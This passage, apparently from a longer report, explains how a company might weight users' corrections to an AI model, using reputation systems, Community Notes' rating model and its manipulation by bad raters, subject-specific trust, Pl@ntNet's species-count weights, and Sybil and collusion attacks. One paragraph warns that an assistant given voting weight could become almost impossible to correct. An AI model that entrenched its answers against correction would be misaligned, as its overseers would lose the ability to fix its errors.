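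Easy check questions make volunteers look more accurate than they are, so the system can give their answers too much weight. Suppose a volunteer spots 90% of the simulated lenses and wrongly marks 10% of the empty images. If this volunteer sees no lens in an image, the system divides the odds of a lens by 9. If they would spot only 60% of real lenses, it should divide the odds by just 2.25. After three such volunteers see no lens in the image, the system has divided the odds by 729 instead of about 11. It may then drop a real lens from the search because it has calculated that a lens is very unlikely.

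The same thing could happen with corrections. Those that get verified answers tend to be about code someone can run, facts someone can look up, and transactions that leave a record. But which disease a rare symptom points to may remain unclear for years. Suppose a user is right 95% of the time about things the company can check and 65% of the time about things it can't. Their track record would give them a log-odds weight of 2.94, nearly five times the 0.62 they deserve on questions the company can't check.

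When some of a user's corrections are hard but not impossible to check, the company can adjust its estimate of the user's accuracy to account for checking fewer of them. Suppose a user has sent 100 corrections that each take a minute to look up and 100 that each take a specialist all afternoon. The company checks 50 of the quick ones at random and finds 45 right, then checks 10 of the slow ones at random and finds 6 right. The raw score is 51 out of 60, or 85%. But the user sent equal numbers of each kind, so a better estimate is the average of 90% and 60%, which is 75%. This works only if the company picks at random within each group. If reviewers choose the slow corrections that look easiest to settle, the estimate will be biased again.

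The 60% is still a rough estimate because it is based on only ten results, so the company might spend more of its audit budget on slow corrections and less on confirming what it already knows about quick ones. It could also weight the two groups separately, and let a good record on quick corrections count only partly towards the weight for slow ones.

Audits can't help with corrections that nobody can verify, so the company has to assume that users who are right about checkable questions are also right about the rest. It can test this assumption indirectly by seeing whether users' accuracy on easy questions predicts their accuracy on the hardest questions it can check. If it doesn't, the company has little reason to trust their track record on even harder questions.

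## Reputation among other users

When a company can't verify a correction, it can ask other users what they think of it and turn their votes into a reputation score for the person who made it. The calculation can be the same as for a track record, but a reputation measures agreement with people rather than with verified answers.

Suppose a user sends ten corrections to a popular misconception about a drug. All ten are right, but most other users believe the misconception and reject eight of them. The user then has a perfect track record but a poor reputation. Reputation is still useful because a company can calculate it for any subject people are willing to vote on, including those with few verified answers.

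### Counting votes about a person

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a simple score for online marketplaces, where buyers and sellers rate each other after a sale. If a person has received r favourable votes and s unfavourable ones, their score is

(r + 1)/(r + s + 2)

A newcomer starts at 0.5, and a user with seven favourable votes and one unfavourable vote scores 0.8. The formula is the same as for a user's mean estimated accuracy under a uniform prior, but with votes in place of verified results. The user who fought the misconception would score 0.92 on verified results and 0.25 on votes.

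A company shouldn't put a reputation score straight into the log-odds formula. A score of 0.8 would give a weight of 1.39, which is correct only if people with that score are right 80% of the time. If check questions showed they were right 65% of the time, the weight should be 0.62.

Jøsang and Ismail also let the votes of reputable people count for more. Suppose one voter gives someone r favourable votes and s unfavourable ones, and the voter has received R favourable and S unfavourable votes from others. The system replaces r with

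2Rr/((S + 2)(r + s + 2) + 2R)

and shrinks s in the same proportion. If R is 8 and S is 0, seven favourable votes and one unfavourable vote shrink to about 3.1 and 0.4, and the score they produce falls from 0.8 to 0.74. If the voter has one vote of each kind, the score is only about 0.58. Votes from someone with no favourable votes count for nothing.

Since people change, the system can also give older votes less weight. Each time a new vote arrives, the system multiplies the old totals by a number between 0 and 1, such as 0.9. At 0.9, the effective total for a person with a long run of favourable votes levels off at about 10. Three unfavourable votes in a row would then lower their score from 0.92 to 0.69. Without this discounting, the same three votes after a hundred favourable ones would leave the score at 0.96.

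### When trusted users' votes count for more

If a vote's influence depends on the voter's reputation, and the voter's reputation depends on other people's votes, a company has to calculate everyone's reputation together. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) shows how to do this for file-sharing networks, where some members passed off fake files as real ones.

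For each member i, EigenTrust subtracts the bad downloads from the good ones that i has had from each other member, and counts any negative result as zero. It then divides these results by their total, so that i has exactly one unit of trust to hand out. The share that goes to member j is c(i, j). Member j's reputation is

t(j) = (1 − a) × [sum over i of c(i, j) × t(i)] + a × p(j)

The sum is the trust that others place in j, weighted by their own reputations. The last term reserves a fraction a of all trust for a few pre-trusted members, such as the network's founders, and p(j) is j's share of it. The computer starts with a guess and repeats the calculation until the numbers stop changing. In a simulated network of 1,000 members, this took fewer than ten rounds.

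In a small example with corrections instead of files, a company's own pharmacist divides her favourable votes equally between Ben and Cara. Ben votes only for Cara, and Cara votes only for the pharmacist. Dan and Eve are colluding and vote only for each other. The table gives each person's share of the trust, first with the pharmacist as the only pre-trusted member and a = 0.2, then with nobody pre-trusted and everyone starting with equal trust.

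| User | Pharmacist pre-trusted | Nobody pre-trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist | 47% | 24% |
| Ben | 19% | 12% |
| Cara | 34% | 24% |
| Dan | 0% | 20% |
| Eve | 0% | 20% |

If nobody is pre-trusted, Dan and Eve each end up with more trust than Ben, who is honest. If the pharmacist is pre-trusted, they get none, however often they praise each other, because no trust reaches them from anyone else. But if Cara gives a tenth of her votes to Dan by mistake, he and Eve together end up with 12% of the trust. Kamvar and colleagues stress that pre-trusted members must not belong to a dishonest group, and suggest choosing very few of them.

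In simulations, EigenTrust greatly reduced fake downloads even when up to 70% of members colluded against it. But file sharing is a favourable setting for such a system because people who download a song soon find out whether it is the right one. Their votes are therefore close to verified answers, whereas people who vote on a drug dose may never find out whether it was correct. EigenTrust also assumes that members who supply good files are honest about other members. A company would have to make the more demanding assumption that users who make good corrections can also recognise them.

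### How Community Notes scores a note

The largest public test of reputation without verified answers is Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X (formerly Twitter). Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. Choosing which notes to display is much the same problem as a company faces in choosing among corrections, though Community Notes does not train a model. X says it shows a note publicly if enough contributors with different points of view rate it as helpful.

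X publishes the ratings and the code. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, some of whom work on Community Notes at X, explain its core model. A rating counts as 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The model predicts the rating that user u will give note n as

μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n)

- μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, about 0.17 in the real data.
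- i(u) is how lenient this user is.
- i(n) is how helpful the note is after allowing for viewpoint.
- f(u) and f(n) are the positions of the user and the note on a single line of disagreement, which usually turns out to be left against right.

The model's only input is the ratings, so it has no data on anyone's politics. It learns every other number by making its predictions as close to the ratings as possible, with a penalty for large values. Users who rate the same notes alike end up on the same side of the line.

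Suppose two users each have a leniency of 0.1, but one is at 0.5 on the line and the other at −0.5. If a note has a helpfulness of 0.2 and a position of 0.6, the model predicts ratings of 0.77 from the first user and 0.17 from the second. If another note has a helpfulness of 0.45 and a position of 0.1, the predictions are 0.77 and 0.67. The first user's predicted rating is the same for both notes, but the model attributes much of the first note's support to shared politics, which doesn't raise its helpfulness score.

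To appear on X, a note normally needs a helpfulness score above 0.40. According to *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026), it must also lie within 0.5 of the centre of the line. Selvam and colleagues add that it needs at least four "helpful" ratings from each side, and sometimes more. In X's data up to January 2025, 59.7% of ratings were "helpful", but only 7.9% of notes had qualified for display. A further 4.0% had the status "not helpful", and 88.1% were still waiting for more ratings.

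### Which raters count

Community Notes does give its raters a reputation, but uses it only to decide whether their ratings count at all. X's guide, Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, described the rules as follows in September 2025. The system scores every note once, removes the raters with low reputations, and scores the notes again. A rater's reputation is

(s − 10h)/t

Here t is the number of the rater's valid ratings, s is how many of them matched the note's eventual status, and h is the number of times the rater called a note helpful when other raters overwhelmingly considered it abusive. The reputation must be at least 0.66.

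A rater who matched the outcome on 14 of 20 notes scores 0.70 and passes. A single vote for an abusive note would lower that to 0.20. A rating is valid only if it comes within 48 hours of the note's creation and, for the most part, before the note gets a status, so people can't improve their scores by agreeing with old decisions. Raters need at least ten ratings, and those who have written notes must also meet standards for how others received those notes.

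This rewards people for predicting the outcome of a vote they take part in. A rater who correctly identifies a misleading note loses reputation if the note ends up with "helpful" status. The filters in the SafetyMix experiments had a similar weakness. Community Notes also doesn't score raters on the roughly seven in eight notes that never reach a clear outcome, and good judgement is probably hardest to find on those notes.

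All the raters who pass count about equally. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, point out that a note's helpfulness is essentially an average. The system subtracts from each rating the value predicted by the rater's leniency and viewpoint, then averages what is left. New raters may even seem especially useful, because the penalty on large values keeps their estimated positions near the centre until they have rated more notes, which makes them look politically neutral.

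Goyal and colleagues propose giving each rater an additional score for how closely their ratings follow the estimated helpfulness of notes, after accounting for leniency and viewpoint. Raters with higher scores get more influence. On 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 American election, this version needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to match the accuracy of the existing one.

Goyal and colleagues' "accuracy" score rewards agreement with an estimate derived from everyone's ratings, since they say that no ground truth exists for a note's quality. The score is therefore still a measure of reputation. They found that it separated good raters from bad ones well in artificial data, where they knew which raters were which.

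### What simulations found

Artificial data also lets researchers count the helpful notes that Community Notes fails to show. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) invented notes and raters. They gave each note a true helpfulness, each rater a true leniency, and both a true position on the line, then generated ratings from these numbers. They ran X's published algorithm on the ratings and compared its decisions with the notes' true helpfulness.

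In an easy test, 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes. The algorithm failed to publish 1.3% of the helpful notes, and 7% of the notes it published were unhelpful. A realistic test had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.84 million ratings, distributed among raters and notes as they are on X. Each note received 92 ratings on average, but the average rater rated less than 1% of the notes.

With these realistic data and only honest raters, the algorithm left more than 40% of the helpful notes unpublished in every condition that Truong and colleagues tested. (Their discussion gives 30% to 40% for the mildest case, which does not quite agree with their results.) The unpublished share rose above 80% when raters differed greatly in leniency. When the notes were highly polarised, almost 80% of those the algorithm published were unhelpful.

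The scarcity of ratings probably explains much of the gap between the two tests, but the notes in the realistic test also varied more in helpfulness. Many of the mistakes were small. In the baseline case, the published notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than those the algorithm should have published. The algorithm's failure to publish some good notes was a more serious problem.

Truong and colleagues then added bad raters, who rated honestly except on notes that deserved to be published, where they swapped "helpful" and "not helpful". The reputation filter caught nearly all of them when they were few. Once about 12% of raters did this consistently, the filter stopped working and the system published only unhelpful notes. The bad raters did not need to coordinate, because there were enough of them to change which notes got "helpful" status. The filter judged all raters against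 those outcomes, which the bad raters' own ratings now matched.

It is less clear that the filter's failure caused the collapse. When Truong and colleagues switched the filter off, error rates hardly changed. This suggests that the false ratings directly caused most of the collapse, and that the filter gave little protection even when it was removing bad raters.

They also tested bad raters who attacked only notes on one side of the line. About 20% of raters had to be bad to suppress all of the targeted notes, and notes on the other side were unaffected. When honest raters were polarised or preferred to rate notes from one side, as few as 5% could suppress nine in ten of the targeted notes. The filter did particularly badly against these attackers because most of the raters it removed were honest.

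### How far the simulations apply

On X, 12% of raters would have been about 138,000 people in June 2025, and the simulations don't show that so many behave this way. The simulated bad raters also knew exactly which notes deserved to be published, which real people don't. The result for uncoordinated bad raters comes from one simulated dataset for each combination of settings. On the other hand, the simulations spread bad raters evenly, while real ones can gather around a particular note. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes, Tow Center speaks to contributors* reports that a Telegram channel asked its subscribers to vote a note down.

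Truong and colleagues had their raters disagree along a single dimension because the algorithm assumes only one. They consider this the most basic test the algorithm should pass, and expect real disagreements, which have more dimensions, to be harder.

Data from X are consistent with the finding that many helpful notes never appear, but they don't prove it, because a low publication rate could mean either that the system is too strict or that most notes are bad. A 2024 report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, tried to distinguish between these explanations. As Truong and colleagues summarise it, 74% of the misleading posts that had accurate notes never displayed them. Notes are also slow to appear, taking an average of 26 hours in Mohammadi and colleagues' study of four years of data, *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025).

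The closest thing to a reply from X is the paper by Selvam and colleagues, who describe the simulations as concurrent work and do not dispute them. They report that a small coordinated group could push some poor notes over the threshold in the core model, and they list safeguards outside that model. One looks for groups of accounts that keep rating the same notes. Another, which X added as a result of the research, recalculates a note's score using only ratings that the system requested from contributors. If the two scores differ too much, the note stays hidden. This should make it harder to push a bad note through, but it would not help a good note that bad raters had voted down, which is the failure that Truong and colleagues studied.

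### Agreement between opponents

The requirement for agreement across political lines is the most original part of Community Notes, and Goldman's likelihood ratio shows what it adds. Suppose a note criticises a left-wing politician. Right-wing raters call such notes helpful 90% of the time when they are true and 80% of the time when they are false, while left-wing raters do so 60% of the time when they are true and 15% when they are false. One right-wing vote for the note then multiplies the odds that it is true by 1.125, and one left-wing vote multiplies them by 4. Ten independent right-wing votes together multiply the odds by about 3.2, which is less than the effect of one left-wing vote.

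Requiring agreement between two sides doesn't help if both would approve a false note as readily as a true one, for instance because they copied the same mistake. The algorithm can discount only errors that follow the divide it has learned between users. Most drug doses have little to do with politics, so requiring agreement between left and right would do little to catch mistakes about them. A company would need agreement between groups likely to make different mistakes, perhaps hospital pharmacists and patients who take the drug.

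The model can also miss divisions that matter. When Andreou and Sirivianos refitted it to 212.9 million real ratings with two lines instead of one, the second line improved its predictions of ratings left out of the fitting. They interpret this line as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and hardly divided left from right, X had published 71.5% of those nearest the centre of the second line, but only 11.7% of those furthest from it.

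Those notes might be worse, because their estimated helpfulness stayed low even with the second dimension included. X has also had reasons for keeping to one dimension. Selvam and colleagues warn that a model with more dimensions might learn divisions over writing style or humour, and then treat agreement across them as meaningful. Goyal and colleagues note that one dimension explains more than 83% of the variation in votes in the US Congress, but Congress votes along party lines much more than people do when they judge medical claims.

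Requiring opponents to agree can also hide a true note that one side refuses to accept. The requirement makes the notes that do appear more credible, and some outside evidence suggests they are accurate. Qualcomm Institute's *Study Finds X’s (Formerly Twitter’s) Community Notes Provide Accurate, Credible Answers* describes a study in the medical journal *JAMA*, led by John Ayers, that checked notes on popular posts about COVID-19 vaccines and found them accurate. The study covered only one subject and only notes that X had published.

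A company correcting an AI model has an advantage over X because specialists can check the facts in many of its disputes. It could use check questions to decide whose votes count, and then look for agreement among those people on corrections it can't verify. Bad raters might still outvote honest ones on a particular correction, but they couldn't change the standard the company uses to judge raters.

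## Trust that depends on the subject

Suppose a cardiologist has answered 100 check questions. She got 86 of 90 right on heart disease and 4 of 10 right on tax, so her overall score is 90% and her log-odds weight is 2.20. She and an accountant then propose different corrections to an answer about a tax rule. The accountant is right about tax 85% of the time, which gives a weight of 1.73, so the company sides with the cardiologist even though she got fewer than half of her tax questions right.

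The 90% average is correct, but nine-tenths of the questions behind it were about hearts, so it mostly reflects that subject. A reputation score has the same problem if the votes behind it came from subjects other than the one in question.

### Experts outside their field

The cardiologist is what *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2019) calls an epistemic trespasser, someone who is competent in one field but passes judgment in another where they lack that competence. In Ballantyne's account, an expert needs both enough of a field's evidence and enough skill to interpret it. The cardiologist can look up the tax code, but doing so doesn't give her the skill to interpret it.

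*Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf* (Ballantyne and Dunning, 2018) gives the example of Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace, and who championed the health benefits of vitamin C even though medical experts denied them. His case is harder to catch than the cardiologist's because vitamin C is a chemical. A company that sorted questions by topic might well have filed his claim under chemistry, where his record was superb.

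Watson (2022) observes that experts sometimes carry their privileged status into subjects outside their specialism. A single score per user automatically extends that status to other subjects, whether or not the user is trying to exploit it.

Someone who only passes on what a specialist told them isn't judging a subject outside their expertise. If a cardiologist repeats her accountant's advice, her correction deserves roughly as much trust as the accountant does.

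Outsiders are sometimes right, too. Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that trespassers, people who make judgements outside their own field, have relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised, although they must also know how and to whom to defer. A cardiologist who has let out a flat for twenty years may know the rules on rental income very well. A company that ignored all doctors' corrections on tax would lose hers, whereas a score based on her tax answers would show whether she knows the subject.

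Some questions belong to several fields at once. Ballantyne calls them hybridized questions, and *On "Epistemic Trespassing" and Intellectual Modesty* gives the example of moving America's electricity grids to renewable energy, which takes both engineering and climatology. An assistant's users might ask whether a patient can deduct the cost of a heart monitor from their taxes. Answering takes a cardiologist to judge whether the monitor is medically necessary and an accountant to judge whether that affects the deduction. A user's trust score in one of these subjects doesn't cover the whole answer, so the company would do better to split a correction to it into separate claims and weight each by the user's score in the relevant subject.

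### How narrow to make a subject

The company could score users on tax, on income tax, or on one country's rules for rental income. The narrower the subject, the more closely a user's past questions resemble the next one, but the fewer there are to judge by. A user who has answered 100 check questions, split evenly among 20 subjects, has answered only five in each.

Suppose this user is right 90% of the time overall, and their accuracy in a single subject typically differs from that by about 9 percentage points (the standard deviation). If the company uses the overall score for every subject, its estimates will typically be off by those 9 points. If it uses only the five answers in each subject, its estimates will typically be off by about 13 points, because chance has a large effect on a score based on five answers. The separate scores become more accurate than the overall score only after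 about ten answers per subject.

Partial pooling uses both. The company estimates accuracy in a subject as

(k + s × q)/(n + s)

where the user got k of n questions in that subject right, q is their overall accuracy, and s is how many answers' worth of influence the overall score has. This is a Beta-Binomial estimate that starts from the user's own average. If v is the standard deviation between subjects, a suitable value for s is q(1 − q)/v² − 1, or about 10 in this example. The typical error after five answers then falls to about 7 points, which is better than either method alone.

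A user with a 90% overall score who gets three out of five right in a new subject has an estimated accuracy there of 80%, instead of the raw 60%. If they go on to get 30 out of 50, the estimate drops to 65%.

Pooling doesn't solve the cardiologist's case, though. Before she has answered any tax questions, the formula gives her 90% on tax, which is just her cardiology score carried over. Setting s to 10 also assumed that subjects differ by about 9 points, which may be reasonable for cardiology and pharmacology but not for cardiology and tax.

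The company can improve on this by pooling towards a different value. Suppose it has asked other doctors about tax and they were right 60% of the time. It can then use 60% for q when it scores any doctor on tax. The table shows the cardiologist's log-odds weight on tax for each starting point, with s fixed at 10 and her raw accuracy on tax fixed at 40%.

| Tax questions answered correctly | Pooled towards her overall 90% | Pooled towards other doctors' 60% |
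|---|---|---|
| None asked yet | 2.20 | 0.41 |
| 2 of 5 | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| 4 of 10 | 0.62 | 0 |
| 16 of 40 | 0 | −0.24 |

With the first starting point, the company needs forty answers to discover that her opinion on tax should carry no weight. With the second it needs ten, and it gives her opinion little weight in the meantime. The same approach works within medicine, where a cardiologist's score on drug doses could start from her score on medicine as a whole.

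### An experiment with simulated specialists

*Trustworthy Active Learning through Reputation and Weighted Voting Mechanisms*, the workshop paper on image classification, gives each annotator a separate reputation for every category of image. The reputation is

α × (agreement with other annotators) + β × (past accuracy)

and the experiments set the two weights to 1 and 0, to ½ each, or to 0 and 1. In effect, the "domains" are single categories, such as the digit 7 or a type of clothing.

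All the annotators are simulated. Each specialises in one of ten categories, chosen at random, and is right in that category about 40%, 70% or 98% of the time, depending on the experiment. In the other nine, the paper's settings make them right only about 22% of the time on average, a sharper divide between subjects than real people's knowledge usually shows.

The number of annotators mattered far more than their skill. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the model's accuracy was between 68% and 71% with five annotators and between 95% and 98% with thirty. This is probably partly because five annotators leave at least half of the ten categories without a specialist, while with thirty, a given category has only a 4% chance of having none. A company that scores users by subject would have a similar problem in subjects where it has no good users.

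The paper is weak evidence that separate scores help. It doesn't compare them with one overall score per annotator, or with equal votes. It compares them with a "baseline" that scored 57% on MNIST, but doesn't define that baseline. With fifteen highly skilled annotators, the model reached 93% when reputation came from agreement and 83% when it came from past accuracy. This contradicts the claim in the paper's discussion that reputation based only on agreement did worst in every MNIST setting.

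### Why Pl@ntNet counts species

Pl@ntNet, an app that identifies plants from photographs, weights corrections from real users on a very large scale. A user uploads a picture, the model suggests species and shows similar pictures, and the user confirms a suggestion or names a different plant. Other users can then vote on the name. Pl@ntNet trains later versions of its model on the results, so someone who rejects a suggestion contributes a correction to an update that all users share.

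*Cooperative learning of Pl@ntNet's Artificial Intelligence algorithm* (Lefort, Affouard and colleagues, 2024) explains how the weighting works and tests it. The journal version appeared in *Methods in Ecology and Evolution* in February 2025.

Lefort and colleagues argue that weighting users by how often they agree with the majority would give botanists less weight than the average user, because so many species are rarely seen. Suppose a beginner names fifty poppies and daisies, and everyone agrees about 49 of them. A botanist names fifty rare plants, and on fifteen of those, two beginners outvote the botanist by choosing a common lookalike. The beginner's agreement rate is 98%, compared with 70% for the botanist, even if the botanist was right every time.

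Agreement rates are also flawed because a picture's only label counts as the majority's choice when nobody else votes on it. A person who names only one plant can therefore have a perfect agreement rate even though nobody has checked their answer. In the data that Lefort and colleagues studied, 310,564 of the 823,251 users had voted only once.

Pl@ntNet instead counts how many different species a user has identified correctly. Naming a thousand poppies adds no more than naming one. Each species a user identifies in their own photographs counts as one, provided that the label has passed Pl@ntNet's tests for validity. A species they identify only in other people's photographs counts as a tenth, because someone standing in front of a plant can see more of it than a photograph shows. The total, rounded to a whole number, is n, and the user's weight is

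n^0.5 − n^0.2 + 0.74

| Species identified | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 1.01 |
| 8 | 2.05 |
| 100 | 8.23 |
| 1,000 | 28.38 |

The second term reduces the weights of people who have identified only a few species. For experienced users, the weight grows roughly with the square root of the number of species, so ten times as many species gives a bit more than three times the weight. Lefort and colleagues say the team calibrated these settings internally to fit prior knowledge, so the weights, unlike log-odds weights, are not estimates of accuracy.

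A user with 100 species has about 11 times a newcomer's weight, and only the ratio between weights affects the outcome of a vote. The log-odds formula would give the same ratio for a choice between two lookalikes if the newcomer were right 60% of the time and the experienced user 99%.

No botanist checks the labels that go into the count. The algorithm starts by giving everyone a weight of 0.74 and finds the winning species for each plant. It then uses those results to count the species each user identified correctly, recalculates the weights, and repeats until the results settle. Scores based on labels they helped choose can reinforce themselves, a danger discussed in a later section.

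### Overruling an experienced user

A label must pass two thresholds before Pl@ntNet treats it as valid and trains on it. The users who support it must have a total weight of at least 2, and they must hold at least 70% of the weight of everyone who voted on that plant. Three newcomers who agree can reach the first threshold. A user who has identified eight species can reach it alone, but someone who has only voted on other people's photographs needs about 75 species to do so.

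Suppose a user with 100 species names a plant, and newcomers object. Five newcomers can suspend the label, even if they don't agree on an alternative, because the user's weight of 8.23 is then only 69% of the total. Twelve newcomers who agree on another label can outvote the user, but they hold only 52% of the weight, so their label isn't valid until 26 of them agree. Two newcomers are enough to suspend the label of a user who has only just reached eight species.

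This makes it easier to cast doubt on an answer than to replace it, which is sensible when a missing training example does less harm than a false one. The same arrangement would suit an assistant that can decline to state a disputed dose, but not one that must keep giving the old answer until somebody validates a new one.

The numbers are sensitive to a newcomer's weight, for which Pl@ntNet's team has published two values. The team's slides from the Collège de France (2024) give a new user a weight of 0.3 and a user with five species a weight of 1.2. Both figures fit the formula if 0.3 replaces 0.74. The table compares what the two versions would require against a user with 100 species.

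| Newcomers needed to | If each weighs 0.74 | If each weighs 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend the label | 5 | 12 |
| Outvote it | 12 | 26 |
| Validate a different species | 26 | 61 |

Lefort and colleagues say that 0.74 is the value used in practice. The slides may show an older setting or a simplified one.

### The test against botanists

Lefort and colleagues tested the algorithm on votes about plants from south-western Europe. From 2017 to October 2023, 823,251 users cast 9 million votes on 6.7 million observations, each made up of one or more pictures of the same plant. The votes covered 11,425 species.

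The researchers could not ask botanists to label millions of plants, so they looked for botanists who already used the app. They asked known experts to name others and added people with confirmed experience from Tela Botanica, a network of botanists. This gave them 98 experts, who had voted on 26,811 of the observations. The researchers treated the experts' answers as correct and removed the four observations on which experts disagreed.

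They compared Pl@ntNet's algorithm with a simple majority vote, a vote weighted by users' agreement with the majority, and a version of the rule used by iNaturalist, another site where people identify wildlife. iNaturalist gives every user equal weight and requires at least two votes and agreement from two-thirds of the voters. The last column below covers only observations that users disagreed about and shows how many of the species named by experts each method kept. This matters because a model can't learn a species that is missing from its training data.

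| Method | Agreement with experts | Experts' species kept in disputed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Pl@ntNet's weights | 99% | almost 90% |
| Weights based on agreement | 98% | 73% |
| Simple majority | 97% | 71% |
| Two-thirds rule | 60% | 41% |

The 60% understates the two-thirds rule's accuracy because the test counted as an error every observation that a method excluded. Only 17,125 of the 26,811 observations had more than one vote, so the rule could not have scored above 64%. Among those it could have labelled, it was right about 94% of the time. The 60% reflects how much data the rule discards when most pictures get only one vote. Across the whole dataset, it kept only 23% of the observations.

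Observations on iNaturalist stay open to further votes, and people who are unsure of the species can agree on a broader group. iNaturalist's early *Identification quality experiment update* compared a sample of observations with more than 3,000 expert identifications and found that 92% of the observations were correct.

The scores of 97% to 99% are also less impressive than they look. The experts' own votes were evidently still in the data, because more than a third of the test observations had no other votes, and the simple majority could not have reached 97% without the experts' votes. Users disagreed about only 1,263 of the observations. On the rest, every vote matched the expert's, so a majority vote was bound to be right.

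The methods differ much more clearly on the disputed cases. If all of the simple majority's errors were among these cases, it got between a quarter and a half of them right, though the published percentages are too rounded to give a narrower range. Pl@ntNet's weights got at least two-thirds right. The algorithm had no information about who the experts were, so counting species seems to be a good way of finding botanists. This result is weaker evidence that the labels are true, since even experts identify plants less reliably from photographs than in the field.

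The results only partly support the argument against agreement rates. Weighting users by agreement did slightly better than weighting them equally. But in disputed cases, where it should fail if the argument is right, it kept far fewer of the experts' species than Pl@ntNet's method did.

### When the model votes

Pl@ntNet's model can name the plant in each picture, so Lefort and colleagues tried counting it as one more user. Its weight rose so sharply that it outweighed the human users. Under the formula, a model that had correctly named 10,000 species in other people's photographs would have an n of 1,000 and a weight of 28.38, more than three users with 100 species each combined.

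The next model would then learn mostly from the previous one's predictions. Lefort and colleagues warn of a feedback loop that could end in mode collapse, in which a model's answers lose their variety. The model also influences users' votes, because users see its suggestions before they choose a name. Giving the model a vote therefore counts some of its influence twice.

To limit this influence, they tried fixing the model's weight at 1.7. Because this is below 2, the model can't validate a label alone. It can just suspend a label supported by two inexperienced users with weights of 1.95 each, because its vote leaves them with slightly less than 70% of the total weight. It can also suspend the label of a single user with up to 26 species, but not that of anyone with more.

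Lefort and colleagues tried this fixed weight in three ways. In the first, the model voted on every observation. In the second, it could suspend labels but not help choose them. In the third, which performed best, it voted only if it gave its answer a probability of at least 70%.

They still advise against using the third version until they have corrected the model's probabilities. Across the expert test set, the model was right more often than its probabilities implied. But on disputed plants, where an extra vote is most likely to change the result, it was overconfident in its strongest predictions, which made up about half of the cases.

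An AI company faces the same choice when it decides how much weight to give an assistant's existing answer against a user's correction. If the assistant earned weight by the same rules as users, it could build up a huge record of correct answers to easy questions and become almost impossible to correct on hard ones.

### Pl@ntNet today

Pl@ntNet has grown considerably since the test. INRAE, the French agricultural research institute, reported in February 2026 that Pl@ntNet had nearly 25 million users and covered more than 75,000 species.

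Pl@ntNet updates users' weights much more often than it updates its model. *Cooperative learning for biodiversity monitoring* (Joly, Bonnet and colleagues, 2023) said that Pl@ntNet recalculates the weights and the validity of labels every night. Lefort's *Cooperative data enrichment algorithms* described monthly retraining of the model. But in October 2026, Pl@ntNet's online release notes, *Utgaveinfo* (2026), dated the last model update to 20 March. Retraining may have become less frequent, or the notes may be out of date. A long gap would at least give users time to overturn a false label before the model is trained on it.

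According to the release notes, curators can now also vote on an identification as curators. This adds an appointed role to a system built on earned scores, though the notes don't specify how much a curator's vote counts.

Pl@ntNet also supplies data to GBIF, an international database of species records. For these records, it calculates a confidence score from both the model's output and the names that users proposed, and requires the contributor's reputation to be above a threshold. It publishes a separate dataset of plants that only the model has identified, and includes them only if the model's probability is above 90%. Researchers can therefore exclude these records.

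### One score for all plants

Pl@ntNet's score measures the breadth of a user's knowledge, and it is the same for every group of plants. Someone who has identified 100 orchids and nothing else has a weight of 8.23 when they name a grass, while a grass specialist with 40 species has a weight of 4.98. If they disagree about a grass, the orchid enthusiast's label leads with 62% of the total weight. That share is too low to pass the second threshold, so neither label enters the training data.

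The count also leaves out mistakes. A user who names 1,000 species and gets 100 right has the same weight as one who names 100 and gets them all right.

Lefort and colleagues did not estimate which species each user confuses with which, because a full table of every possible confusion for every user would contain about 10¹⁴ numbers, and the dataset has an average of only eleven votes per user. Scoring users by plant family would be more realistic. Pl@ntNet could give frequent contributors a score for each family, pooled towards their overall score, and give everyone else a single overall score.

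Even reputation earned within one hobby can be too broad a measure for the people who rely on it. When iNaturalist used reputation earned on the site to choose validators for a larger accuracy experiment, some users distrusted the validators, worrying that they would agree with species names they could not have worked out independently. The instructions were to name only the family or order in such cases. Pl@ntNet now accepts and validates identifications at genus and family level, so its users can also give a broader name when they don't know the species. Those answers could supply some of the evidence for family scores, although its release notes mention no plans for such scores.

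## Gaming the score

An assistant that gives advice on drugs, investments or elections is a more tempting target for manipulation than Pl@ntNet, because few people would gain from misidentified plants. If the assistant's maker weights users' corrections, the easiest way to change its answers may be to get a high weight dishonestly. The table lists the main ways to do this, a defence against each, and the defence's drawbacks for honest users.

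| Way to gain influence | Defence | Cost of the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Open many accounts | Verify identities, or make new accounts earn their weight | Less privacy, or a long wait for newcomers |
| Replace a discredited account | Start every account at the bottom | Newcomers get the same treatment as known liars |
| Trade praise | Trace all trust back to people the company chose | Good users outside that circle get no influence |
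| Make easy contributions | Credit only improvements to the current answer | Useful confirmations earn little |
| Behave well, then betray | Let old results fade, and check important claims whoever sends them | Less stable scores and more reviewing |
| Organise other users | Count a coordinated group as one voter | People who agree because they are right lose influence too |

### Many accounts

A Sybil attack is one person acting through many accounts to gain influence. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) gave the attack its name and showed why it is hard to prevent. In the paper's model, computers have no information about each other except the messages they exchange. Two account owners can prove they are different people only by doing something one owner could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time. An attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest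 participant can therefore pass as ten participants. If the puzzles arrive at different times, the attacker can solve them one after another and pass as any number of participants.

Having established users vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a company accepts any account that five existing users vouch for. An attacker who gets five accounts accepted can use them to vouch for as many more as they like. EigenTrust's pre-trusted members are a defence against this kind of mutual praise.

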